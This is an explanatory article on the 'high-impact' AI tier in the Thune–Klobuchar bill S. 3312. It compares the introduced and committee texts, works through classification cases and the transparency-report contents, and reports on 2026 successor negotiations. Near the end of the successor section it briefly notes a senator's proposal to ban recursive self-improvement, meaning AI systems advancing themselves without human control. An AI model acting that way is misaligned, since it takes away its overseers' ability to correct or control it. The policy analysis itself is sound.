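# High-impact AI systems in the Thune–Klobuchar AI accountability bill (S. 3312)

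## The bill, its two risk tiers and what became of it

A high-impact artificial intelligence system is a legal category in the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a U.S. Senate bill that never became law. The category covers AI that decides whether a person gets something they need, such as a home, a job or a loan, in a way that endangers safety or rights. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the bill as S. 3312 on November 15, 2023, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, as its lead cosponsor.

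The bill exists in two texts. Thune filed the introduced text in November 2023. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation approved a full replacement, the committee text, on July 31, 2024. Both have the same basic structure, but most of the definitions and duties differ, so a statement about "the bill" is often true of only one.

In both, the first half deals with research: ways to trace where online content comes from, methods for detecting AI-generated media, and a study of what keeps federal agencies from using AI. The second half, on accountability, sets out the two regulated tiers. The lower tier is high-impact systems. The upper tier is critical-impact systems, which are used in biometric identification without consent, critical infrastructure or criminal justice. A separate rule would have required online platforms to tell users when generative AI produced the content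 they were seeing, regardless of the system's tier.

### Regulation by use

A system's use determines its tier, and neither text sets a threshold of computing power, model size or training cost. The committee text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A small model that scores rental applicants meets that definition, as does a large language model. Even the largest model would have fallen outside both tiers unless someone put it to one of the listed uses.

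This approach suits the harms of the lower tier well. A tenant-screening tool can shut a family out of housing even if little computing power went into it, so computing power is a poor guide to the danger. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, because the danger comes from what the model can do, which a list of intended uses may not include.

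In both texts and both tiers, a listed use counted only if it also posed a significant risk to safety or a threat to constitutional rights. Both tiers excluded systems that only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would use.

### The two tiers side by side

The committee text describes more fully how the tiers would have worked. Its upper tier relies heavily on the testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems, which the bill abbreviates as TEVV. The Secretary of Commerce ("the Secretary") would have received the filings in both tiers.

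| Committee text | High-impact system (lower tier) | Critical-impact system (upper tier) |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | A person's access to necessities such as housing, employment or credit | Biometric identification without consent, critical infrastructure, criminal justice |
| Who carries the main duty | Every deployer | Nongovernmental deployers only |
| What the deployer files | A transparency report | A report outlining a risk management assessment |
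| First deadline | Before deployment | Assessment at least 30 days before deployment; report within 90 days of completing it |
| Repetition | Every year, and after a material change of purpose or data | At least every two years |
| Binding TEVV standards | None | Yes, once the Secretary issues them |
| Certification | None | The deployer certifies its own compliance |

The committee changed which systems fall in the upper tier as well as the tier's duties. The bill as introduced covered the direct management of all critical infrastructure and of infrastructure in space. The committee dropped space and kept six groups: transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, and the supply of water and hazardous materials. It also limited the criminal justice category to the actions of governments and their contractors. But it widened the tier by letting systems qualify even if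 they only facilitated a human official's decision.

The upper tier's duties fall on a "critical-impact AI organization", which both texts define as a nongovernmental deployer. A police department that ran its own face-matching system would therefore not have had to perform an assessment, but a contractor that ran the same system for the department would have. The lower tier is not limited to nongovernmental bodies.

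An upper-tier deployer first had to complete a risk management assessment showing, through a documented TEVV process, how the organization was handling four subjects: its policies on AI risk, the structure and capabilities of the system, its methods of measuring risk, and its resources for managing risk. The committee text lists nearly the same four subjects for the lower tier's transparency report. The upper tier was stricter because a deployer had to support its account with documented testing and, later, meet standards that others had written.

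The upper tier's filing schedule was in some ways looser than the lower tier's. An upper-tier deployer that finished its assessment exactly 30 days before launch would have had until 60 days after launch to send the Secretary the report, whereas a lower-tier deployer would have had to file before launch. The Secretary also could not have blocked an upper-tier system's release because of what its report contained.

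The binding standards would have taken time. Under the committee text, the Secretary had 180 days from enactment to appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 members, drawn from companies, universities, consumer groups and labor organizations, among others. A three-year plan for certification was due within a year. The Secretary had to send that plan to the advisory committee and Congress before issuing any TEVV standard, and had to publish each proposed standard for public comment. A finished standard would normally have taken effect between 180 days and one year after it was issued. The text sets no deadline for the first standard. It also specifies that the power to write standards did not let the Secretary enforce a requirement against an upper-tier deployer before the standard behind it was in place.

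Once a standard applied, the deployer would have certified to the Secretary that its system complied. The committee text required no outside auditor, but it barred an organization from certifying if, exercising reasonable care, it would have known the certification to be materially false or misleading. An organization that found its system out of compliance would have had to notify the Secretary without undue delay, fix the problem and send a written account within 10 days. The Secretary could have granted temporary exemptions, for instance to let a deployer try out a new feature that was at least as safe as the standard required.

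The introduced text has sections under the same two headings, risk management assessment and certification, so the basic division between the tiers dates from the bill's introduction. The committee text would have required the Secretary to consider the lower tier's transparency reports when writing standards for the upper tier. A report about a hiring tool could therefore have influenced the rules for a system that manages a pipeline, although no TEVV standard would have bound the hiring tool itself.

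### Deployers, developers and end users

In both tiers, the main duties fall on the deployer. The introduced text defines a deployer as an entity that uses or operates an AI system, internally or for third parties, and excludes an entity that is "solely an end user". It does not define "end user", which is a serious gap because a company that buys a system and starts using it could plausibly claim to be either a deployer or an end user.

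The committee text closes the gap in two ways. It expands the definition of a deployer to include any entity that substantially modifies an AI system or trains one on new data. It also defines an end user as an entity that obtains a system from a deployer, uses it without substantially modifying it, and can point to a transparency report or risk assessment that the deployer has submitted for it.

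Suppose a bank buys a high-impact credit-scoring system from a vendor that operates such systems for its clients. If the vendor has filed the transparency report and the bank runs the system as delivered, the bank is an end user and does not have to file a report. If the bank retrains the system on its own loan records, it becomes a deployer and must file its own report. If the vendor has not filed, the bank does not fit the definition of an end user and, because it operates the system, appears to be a deployer. A careful buyer would therefore have wanted proof of the vendor's filing before signing the contract.

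Both texts define a developer as an entity that designs, codes, produces or owns the underlying system and is not its deployer. A company that built a hiring tool and also ran it would have counted as its deployer. The committee text adds the word "initially", which separates the company that built the baseline model from those that later adapt it.

Under the committee text, a developer that agreed to supply a deployer would have had to provide the information the deployer reasonably needed for its own filing, such as an overview of the training data and the system's known risks. The tiers would have reached the makers of large general-purpose models only through this duty, which began when a model maker agreed to supply a customer whose use was regulated.

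### From introduction to expiry

The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) lists six senators as sponsors when the bill was introduced, all of them members of the Commerce Committee. They were Thune and Klobuchar, Republicans Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, and Democrats John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, later cosponsored it, so each party had four senators on the bill. IBM and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also supported it.

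The committee approved its replacement text on July 31, 2024. On December 18, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, reported the bill to the full Senate, which placed it on its calendar as No. 723. This made the bill eligible for a vote but did not schedule one.

Cantwell reported the bill without a written report, the document in which a committee usually explains a bill's purpose and why it changed the text. The committee rewrote the definition of the high-impact tier and the contents of that tier's transparency report but left no official account of its reasons, so readers have to infer them by comparing the two texts.

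That Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 16 days after the bill reached the calendar. The Senate had held no floor vote on it, and the bill expired, as all unfinished bills do at the end of a Congress. The late date left little time for a vote, but no documented evidence shows why the bill went no further. Senators' public disagreements over AI legislation in 2026 are weak evidence about December 2024, because they concerned a different draft in a different political climate.

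### The 2026 successor

Thune became majority leader in January 2025. By September 2026 he, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working on a new AI bill. They had not released its text as of September 15. Aides said it builds on the legislation Thune and Klobuchar had moved out of committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

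Accounts of its content suggest a different target. The bill would force companies that create frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day, to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) similarly describes the proposal under negotiation between Klobuchar and Republicans as requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm.

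The aides' claim and these descriptions can both be right. S. 3312 relied on companies to examine their own systems and report to a federal department, and the new bill appears to keep that method. The trigger seems to have changed from how a system is used to how powerful a model is. None of these descriptions mentions housing, credit or employment, so only a published text could show whether the successor keeps a high-impact tier.

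On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They had not done so by September 23, when Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Klobuchar was first trying to recruit more Democrats, among them Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware. Thune said the Democrats had two main objections. The draft let companies opt into testing before deployment, but the Democrats wanted testing to be mandatory. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to have authority to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

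That second dispute is a little surprising, because the committee text of S. 3312, which carried Thune's name, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding standards for critical-impact systems after public comment. If Thune described the 2026 negotiations accurately, the Republican side had become warier of a power that its own earlier bill would have granted, at least for the upper tier.

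By September 29 the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz added that because there was no bipartisan agreement, any markup (the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill) would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

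After the election, neither lead sponsor will keep the Senate position they had been negotiating from. Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, so Thune will not be majority leader in the next Congress. Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota midway through her Senate term and has indicated that she will appoint her own temporary replacement, according to CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026). She takes office in January. A bill that does not pass in the lame-duck session would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, without her in the Senate.

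The Democrats competing to lead that Senate have framed the AI debate differently. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, Giella reported. His proposal is close to the testing demand that divided the September negotiators. He was replying to a November 19 letter from Hickenlooper (2026), one of S. 3312's six original sponsors, who called the Senate too slow on AI and asked for a plan from the next leader's first day. Hickenlooper wanted support for third-party evaluation, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control. He did not mention S. 3312 or AI decisions about housing and credit.

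## Deciding whether a system is high-impact

Section 201(10) of the U.S. Senate bill defines a high-impact system as one that passes all four of its tests. Deployers would have had to apply these tests to their own systems, because neither text has the Commerce Department classify systems in advance.

| Test | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Produces outputs for human-defined objectives, with varying adaptability and autonomy | Infers from its input how to produce outputs |
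| It is not solely for defense or intelligence use | Required | Required |
| It decides access to a listed good | Someone developed it to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance | Someone deployed it to decide, or to substantially replace human discretion, about access to any of those six or to government services |
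| It meets the harm condition | Significant risk to constitutional rights or to safety | Significant risk to safety, or violation of rights under the Constitution or federal law |

The texts do not define several of these terms, and no court or agency ever interpreted them. Any discussion below that goes beyond the wording is interpretation.

### AI systems outside defense and intelligence

The definition of an AI system matters mostly for simple software. Suppose a landlord's program rejects everyone whose income is less than three times the rent. Under the committee text, the program is probably not an AI system, because a programmer wrote the rule and the program infers nothing. It is probably not one under the introduced text either, since a fixed rule has almost no adaptability, but that text is worded more loosely. A model that learned from past tenancies which applicants tend to miss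 payments would be an AI system under either text.

The committee also dropped the requirement that humans define the system's objectives. Section 201 of the committee's text refers to "explicit and implicit objectives", while section 101 has "explicit or implicit". Read literally, the "and" would exclude a system with only explicit objectives, which the committee probably did not intend.

The exclusion for defense and intelligence depends on the word "solely". A system that only the Army uses to allocate housing is outside the tier, but the exclusion does not cover a private landlord who deploys the same product, or a civilian agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. The provision also wrongly cites section 3094(e) of the National Security Act of 1947, using the section's number in the U.S. Code. The committee substituted the correct number, 504(e), in the upper tier's definition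 but not in the lower tier's.

### Decisions about access

The introduced text, reproduced in the Congressional Record, covers a system "specifically developed with the intended purpose" of making the listed decisions, so the test depends on what the developer intended. The committee text covers a system "specifically deployed" to make them, so the test depends instead on how the deployer uses it. This is the committee's most important change for general-purpose AI, because a deployer can use a model for these decisions even if it was built for no particular purpose.

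The texts also describe the decision differently. The introduced text requires "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access, but does not define which effects are similarly significant. The committee text omits that phrase and instead requires the system to make the decision or "substantially replace the discretionary human decisionmaking process", but does not define how much replacement is substantial.

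Under the committee text, a tool that only advises a human probably falls outside the lower tier. The upper tier's definition covers systems that "substantially replace or facilitate" human decisions, while the lower tier's definition omits "facilitate". Courts usually presume that such a difference within one statute is deliberate. The introduced text is less clear, but its definition of an AI system lists recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, which suggests that a system does not make decisions if it only makes recommendations.

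Both texts concern the access of "an individual", so a system that evaluates loans to corporations would not seem to count. Whether access includes the terms on which someone gets a good is less clear. For example, an insurer's model might accept every applicant but charge some of them a premium they cannot pay. The introduced text could cover that model because it refers to significant effects on access. The committee text, which refers to decisions "regarding the access of an individual", could cover it too, but an insurer could reasonably have argued that pricing is a separate decision.

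### Significant risk

The introduced text defines a significant risk of harm to people as "a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk", so all four qualities must be present. The committee text accepts either a risk of harm that is high-impact, severe, high-intensity or long-duration, or a high probability of substantial harm.

The difference is large for rare but serious errors. An insurer's system that decides which treatments to cover might wrongly refuse urgent care to one patient in 10,000. The harm to that patient could be severe, intense and permanent, but it is not probable, so the system does not meet the introduced text's definition. Under the committee text, severity alone is enough. The text sets no minimum probability, so read literally, it would cover even a remote chance of severe harm.

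The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had asked for almost exactly this change about ten weeks before the committee vote. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) argued that many major AI risks are intense or long-lasting but relatively improbable, and proposed deleting "a combination of" and replacing "and" with "or". The committee's text makes most of this change, but high probability alone is still not enough because the harm must also be substantial. The similarity does not prove that the institute caused the change.

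The broader definition has a limited effect because the committee text applies "significant risk" only to safety, which neither text defines. Refusing someone medical treatment plainly endangers their safety, and refusing a family housing in winter may do so too. A rejected mortgage or job application is much harder to describe as a safety risk, unless safety includes financial security. For most credit and employment decisions, the classification would therefore have depended on the other half of the harm condition, which concerns rights.

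### Rights under the Constitution and federal law

The introduced text covers systems that pose a significant risk to rights "afforded under the Constitution of the United States". But the Constitution mostly restrains governments. A public housing authority that arbitrarily rejects applicants may violate their right to due process, but a private landlord who does the same generally does not. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery is one of the few constitutional rules that bind private parties directly.

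On a strict reading, a private company's system could qualify as high-impact under the introduced text almost only by endangering safety, and the risk would have to be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting all at once. Few hiring or lending systems would qualify, which is odd because the bill's list consists largely of things that private companies provide. A court might have avoided this result by reading "rights" to mean interests that the Constitution protects, such as equal treatment, regardless of who threatens them. The introduced text offers little direct support for that reading.

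The committee largely solved this problem by adding "or Federal law". The Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 all restrict private companies. A lender whose system rejected applicants because of their race would violate a federal right even though the Constitution does not bind the lender. Adding government services to the list also fits the rights condition well, because agencies, which the Constitution does bind, often deploy the systems that decide on public benefits.

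But the committee also changed the test for rights from a risk to a violation. Under its text, a system qualifies if it works "in a manner that" poses a significant risk to safety "or violates rights". The word "significant" applies only to the safety risk, and a possibility of discrimination does not appear to be enough.

This creates a serious problem for a tier that relies on companies to classify themselves. A deployer had to file its transparency report before deployment, when the system had not yet been used to make decisions about anyone. To classify the system as high-impact on the rights ground, the deployer would have had to conclude that it would break the law. A company that reached that conclusion would have had much more reason to fix or abandon the system than to deploy it and report it to a federal department. A company that expected no violation would have seen no duty to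 report.

The Future of Life Institute had raised a milder form of this objection to the introduced text. It warned that organizations could escape the bill's requirements by not expecting their systems to be risky, or by claiming not to. The institute wanted to delete the harm condition from both tiers, presume that systems with these functions were risky, and use the assessments to determine how risky they were. The committee kept the condition and, by requiring a violation, made the part about rights harder for a deployer to apply honestly in advance.

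The rights ground could still have mattered after deployment. If a court found that a lender's system discriminated, the Secretary could have argued that the system had always been high-impact and that the lender should have reported it. The tier would then have been a way to penalize companies for not reporting systems that courts later found unlawful, a much narrower use than giving the government early notice of risky systems.

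The committee text also omits the words "or Federal law" from the definition it repeats in section 204, where the definition applies to guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have written for federal agencies. A hiring system that violated Title VII but endangered nobody's safety and violated no constitutional right would have been high-impact for its deployer's report, but the guidelines would not have covered it. The two definitions had matching harm conditions in the introduced text. The committee most likely amended one copy and overlooked the other, although the upper tier's harm condition omits federal law as well.

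### Three cases

A property company might use vendor-built software to screen rental applicants. The software learned from past tenancies and rejects people without human review. It passes the access test under both texts, but on a strict reading it probably falls outside the introduced text's high-impact tier. The company is private, so the risk to constitutional rights is slight. A rejected applicant can often apply elsewhere, so it is hard to show a danger to safety with all four required qualities. A public housing authority using the same software would come closer to meeting the risk condition.

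Under the committee text, software that screens housing applicants is high-impact if it violates the Fair Housing Act, for instance by rejecting people because of a disability, or if its rejections create a risk of severe or long-lasting harm to applicants' safety. A company that believed its software was lawful and safe would therefore have concluded that it had nothing to file, even if the software was built to do exactly what the tier describes.

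Now suppose the company uses a general chatbot to read the applications and reject some applicants. Under the introduced text, the chatbot is not high-impact, no matter how many applicants it rejects, because its developer did not build it specifically to decide who gets housing. That argument might be weaker if the company wrote permanent screening instructions and connected the chatbot to its application form, since the company would then arguably have developed a new system for that purpose. The introduced text does not specify how much adaptation that would take.

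The committee text treats the chatbot like the purpose-built software if the company "specifically deployed" it to screen applicants. The same harm condition then applies. The word "specifically" leaves some room for dispute. If the company provided the chatbot for office correspondence and one leasing agent began pasting applications into it, the company could argue that it never deployed the chatbot for screening. That argument would weaken if managers knew about the practice and let it continue.

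The third system ranks 500 résumés for a recruiter, who reviews the ranking before choosing whom to interview. Under the introduced text, its developer could argue that it built the system to recommend candidates and leave the decision to the recruiter. Under the committee text, the outcome depends more on what the recruiter does. A recruiter who reads all 500 résumés and treats the ranking as one consideration still exercises discretion, and the system merely facilitates the choice. If the recruiter opens only the top 20, the ranking has in effect eliminated the other 480 applicants, and the system has substantially replaced human judgment about them. The same product could therefore meet the access test at one employer but not at another.

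The ranker would rarely endanger anyone's safety, so its classification under the committee text would also depend on whether it violated federal employment law, which is itself in dispute. Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately screens out one group. A ranker that scores one racial group lower could lead to such a claim even if it never receives applicants' race.

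The Justice Department concluded on June 9, 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidance on hiring tests, are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring policy, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The opinion left Title VII in place. But if the committee text had been law, a Commerce Department that followed the opinion might have seen no violation in a ranker that an earlier administration would have considered unlawful. The ranker could then have moved out of the high-impact tier with no change to the software or the bill.

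### Criticism of the tier's scope

Early commentary mostly treated the tier as wide. The day after Thune introduced the bill, DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023) called the high-impact definition "broad". The law firm expected the tier's reporting duties to have perhaps the greatest effect of any part of the bill, because far more systems would be high-impact than critical-impact. "Broad" is a fair description of the list of goods, which affects most people's lives, but it gives too little weight to the harm condition, which on a strict reading would have excluded most of the private systems that the list seems to cover.

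In *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* (December 2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the bill's general approach but predicted continuing controversy over which systems belonged in which tier. He suggested narrowing the definition of "a critical-impact or high-impact AI system" or relying more on voluntary best practices. He would have preferred to leave AI harms to existing agencies and courts.

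The R Street Institute's later account of a Senate hearing, *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*, summarized this as a call to narrow the high-impact rules, but his paper was less specific. The passage was a response to several objections, including one from an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, who called the upper tier's scope "incredibly broad".

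The committee gave Thierer part of what he suggested. It narrowed the lower tier by requiring a violation of rights, and probably also by focusing on systems that replace human discretion. But it widened the tier by adding government services and federal law, relaxing the definition of significant risk, and removing the need to show what a developer had intended. For a landlord using a general chatbot, the committee text was clearly broader than the bill as introduced.

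The Future of Life Institute's main complaint about scope was that it was too narrow. The institute wanted the upper tier to include advanced general-purpose AI, which it defined as systems more capable than GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. It argued that such systems can develop abilities nobody trained them to have and that customers may use them in ways nobody anticipated, so developers should evaluate them before release whatever their intended use. The committee did not adopt the proposal.

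The institute also wanted both tiers to cover uses that a company could reasonably expect, because intent is hard to prove. The committee met this request only in part. Its deployment test removes the need to prove a developer's intent in the lower tier, but applies only once someone deploys the system for a listed decision. A model maker would not have had any duty under the lower tier just because it foresaw that landlords would use its chatbot to screen tenants.

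### "High-impact AI" in federal agencies

The term "high-impact" has a different meaning in memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI and places no duties on private landlords, lenders or employers. It treats AI as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The subjects it covers overlap with the bill's and include education, housing, insurance, credit and employment (ML Strategies, 2025). The memo was still in use in autumn 2026. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect that September includes provisions on sharing AI code that align with the memo, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

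The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including federal employment decisions, and an official who disagrees about a particular use must document the reasons. S. 3312 had no such presumption, and a private employer that decided its résumé ranker was not high-impact would not have had to record why.

Even with the presumption, human review can take a tool out of the high-impact category. OPM's August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises agencies on how to classify hiring tools. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM concluded AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected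 that a tool can escape the safeguards even when its summaries and recommendations strongly influence who gets hired. The same objection applies to the committee text of S. 3312, which would have excluded a ranking tool that shaped a recruiter's choice without substantially replacing it.

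## Preparing the transparency report

A deployer that classified its system as high-impact would next have prepared a transparency report under section 203. The timing rules are almost the same in both texts, but the contents of the report are very different.

### When the report is due

Both texts require the report before deployment and every year after that. They also require an update after a material change to the system's purpose or the type of data it processes or trains on. Neither text defines "material" or sets a deadline for the update.

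The update rule does not cover changes to the model. A landlord could switch to another vendor's scoring model, trained on the same kinds of records, and report nothing until the next annual filing, even if the new model rejected quite different applicants.

Section 203 has no effective date, and a federal law without one normally takes effect on the day of enactment. A company launching a system the following week would therefore have needed a report ready. It is unclear when a report was due for a system already in use, because its operator could not file "before deploying" and the annual duty seems to run from that first report. On one reading, an existing system needed no report until its deployer materially changed it. On another, its operator had to file at once, because any organization that operates a system is a deployer, regardless of when it started. The second reading fits the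 bill's purpose better, since the first would have left out every system already used to decide who got a home or a loan. But a company would have had a reasonable argument for the first reading.

### The introduced text's list

The introduced text, in the Congressional Record, requires a report on the system's "design and safety plans". Every report must cover:

- the system's purpose, intended use cases, deployment context and benefits
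- the data it takes in once deployed
- the processes and testing before each deployment to ensure that it is safe, reliable and effective
- any third-party AI systems or datasets that the deployer relies on to train or operate it
- monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users, including how the deployer handles problems as they arise

The deployer must include three more items only "if available": the categories and formats of any data it used to retrain the system, performance metrics and known limitations, and transparency measures such as notices telling people that the system is in use. This qualification is a weakness because a deployer that has never measured its system's accuracy has no metrics to report, and the list gives it no reason to start. The list also includes the system's benefits but has no matching entry for its risks. The closest items are safety testing and known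 limitations.

### The committee text's four headings

The committee replaced this list with four headings that follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a short guide for software engineers, summarizes the manage function as prioritizing, responding to and recovering from risks.

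| NIST function | What the organization does | What the committee text's report covers |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Risk policies across the organization: legal requirements, traits of trustworthy AI, risk tolerance and controls |
| Map | Establishes the system's context and identifies risks | The system's structure, context and capabilities: targeted uses, expected costs and benefits, and the risks and benefits of each component |
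| Measure | Analyzes and monitors risks | Methods and metrics, evaluation for trustworthiness, tracking of risks over time, and feedback on how well the measurements work |
| Manage | Prioritizes risks and responds to them | Resources for managing risk: priorities, strategies, monitoring, and plans for response, recovery and communication |

The four items under the first heading are worded nearly the same as the first four entries in NIST's table for the govern function, except that NIST describes a result and the committee asks how the organization achieves it. For example, one NIST entry is that an organization understands, manages and documents its legal requirements, and the deployer would have had to explain how it does so.

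In borrowing from NIST, the committee left out the category on how a system affects individuals, groups and communities, which is probably the most relevant one for a person refused a home. It also left out NIST's entry on evaluating fairness and bias. NIST says its actions are not a checklist and lets organizations choose among them, whereas section 203 would have made every heading compulsory.

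NIST is now revising the framework. Both texts require deployers and developers to consider the best practices in the framework's most recent version, so a revision would have changed what they had to consider. But the four headings would have stayed the same until Congress amended them.

### What the committee gained and lost

The committee seems to have taken the headings from the bill's upper tier, because section 206(b) of the introduced text already used them for the critical-impact risk assessment. The committee text lists the same 15 sub-items for both tiers, with small differences in wording.

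The committee changed one of the shared items. In the introduced text, the upper tier's list of traits of trustworthy AI ends with "fair with harmful bias managed". The committee text refers instead, in both tiers, to protecting constitutional rights and complying with federal law. Under the committee text, a report on a lending or housing system would therefore have had to address bias only as far as the law did.

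The new headings usefully required the deployer to discuss costs and risks as well as benefits, and to describe its methods of measurement whether or not it already had any. They also covered what the deployer would do when something went wrong. A company that already followed the NIST framework or had systems in both tiers could have reused much of its paperwork.

But most of the concrete items disappeared. The system's purpose, uses, context and benefits remain, in slightly different words, under the second heading. The committee text no longer asks for:

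- the data the system takes in, or the data the deployer used to retrain it
- the tests the deployer ran before each deployment
- the names of third-party systems and datasets
- the system's known limitations
- notices to the people it makes decisions about
- safeguards for users

No item required a deployer to mention any of these, though it might have done so anyway, for instance by naming a purchased dataset when it described the risks of each component. The items omitted data even though a change in the type of data required an updated report. A deployer could have switched from bank records to social media posts and sent the Secretary an update that mentioned neither.

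Three of the four headings mainly concern the organization, and only the second is specifically about the system. A company with ten high-impact systems would have had to file ten reports that could have shared much of their text. Under the committee's version, the Secretary would have learned more about how a company manages risk and less about what a particular system does. That is a poor trade-off, because the high-impact tier exists to address the effects of particular systems on people.

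### What the developer hands over

Both texts require the developer to give its deployers the information they reasonably need for the report. The introduced text applies the upper tier's developer duties to the lower tier by cross-reference, while the committee text writes them out in section 203. The developer must provide:

- an overview of the training data, including its size, its sources, and any copyrighted or personal information in it
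- documentation of the model, including its size, its architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- its known capabilities, limitations and risks
- its intended purpose, with a list of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses and users

The committee expanded several of these requirements. The developer would also have had to describe any steps it took to remove copyrighted material and protect personal information, disclose risks it could reasonably have foreseen, and recommend safeguards against uses outside the intended purpose. Neither text sets a deadline for giving the deployer this information, so the deployer would have needed one in its contract with the developer.

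Under the committee text, much of this information would have stayed with the deployer. The developer would have had to tell the deployer the size and sources of its training data, but none of the four headings covers passing those facts on to the Secretary. The disclosure would still have helped a landlord or employer choose between products.

The committee text also adds section 209, which gives an entity that is both a deployer and a developer the duties of both. This conflicts with the definition of a developer, which excludes the deployer of the same system. Section 209 would clearly apply to a company that builds one system and deploys another, but that company would have both sets of duties without it.

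### An invented example

The two tables below show how a report might have looked for a purpose-built tenant-screening system. The company, the system and all the figures are invented. The company rents out 6,000 apartments and has retrained a vendor's software on its own records, which makes the company a deployer. For this example, we assume the software meets the definition of a high-impact system in both texts.

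| Introduced text | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and use cases | Accepts or rejects applications for apartments; not used for lease renewals |
| Deployment context | Runs when someone applies online; staff do not review rejections |
| Benefits | Applicants get an answer in an hour instead of three days |
| Input data | Income, credit file, rental history, eviction court records |
| Retraining data, if available | Tables of rent payments from 18,000 past tenancies |
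| Metrics and limitations, if available | Predicted missed payments correctly in 81% of test cases; less accurate for people with short credit histories |
| Notices, if available | The application form states that software makes the decision |
| Testing before deployment | Compared the software's decisions with those of staff on 2,000 old applications |
| Third-party systems and data | The vendor's baseline model; court records from a data broker |
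| Monitoring and safeguards | Monthly review of complaints; a manager reconsiders a rejection on request |

| Committee text | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Organizational risk policies | Lawyers review every AI system for compliance with housing law; the company accepts little risk in decisions about tenants, so it reviews those systems every year |
| Structure, context and capabilities | Predicts missed rent and rejects applicants above a set risk level; saves staff time but will wrongly reject some people; the company lists the risks of the model and of each data source |
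| Methods of measuring risk | Tracks error rates every quarter, keeps a log of known risks, and asks leasing staff whether the figures miss problems they see |
| Resources for managing risk | Two analysts, who treat wrongful rejections as the top priority; a plan for returning to manual review and informing applicants if the software fails |

An official reading the first report could ask whether the data broker's court records are accurate and why the software does worse for people with short credit histories. The second report shows that the company has a way of finding such problems but doesn't disclose either problem. Neither text requires the deployer to report how many applicants the system rejected or whether it rejected some groups more often, even in the annual reports, when the deployer would have a year of results.

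### Confidentiality and publication

Under the introduced text, section 203 does not require a deployer to disclose in its transparency report information "relating to" a trade secret or other protected intellectual property, confidential business information, or privileged information.

The Future of Life Institute objected that most of the relevant information about an AI system could fit one of these categories, and that the Secretary would have no way to notice what was missing. It pointed out that companies routinely give sensitive information to government agencies. The institute proposed limiting the protection to information not needed to meet the bill's requirements, and said the bill should reaffirm the confidentiality of whatever companies submitted.

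The committee did not adopt that proposal, but it narrowed the clause. It dropped privileged information and replaced "relating to" with "constituting", so a deployer could no longer withhold a fact merely because it related to a trade secret. But confidential business information stayed exempt and undefined, and a company could plausibly apply that label to its test results. Neither text requires a deployer to say that it has withheld something. The institute's objection applies most strongly to the introduced text, which requires specific facts about data, testing and suppliers. The committee's version covers policies and methods, which are easier to describe without revealing a secret.

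The clause protects only deployers. A developer would have had to give its customers the size and architecture of its model, which some AI companies keep secret. Section 203 contains no exception that would let the developer withhold these details.

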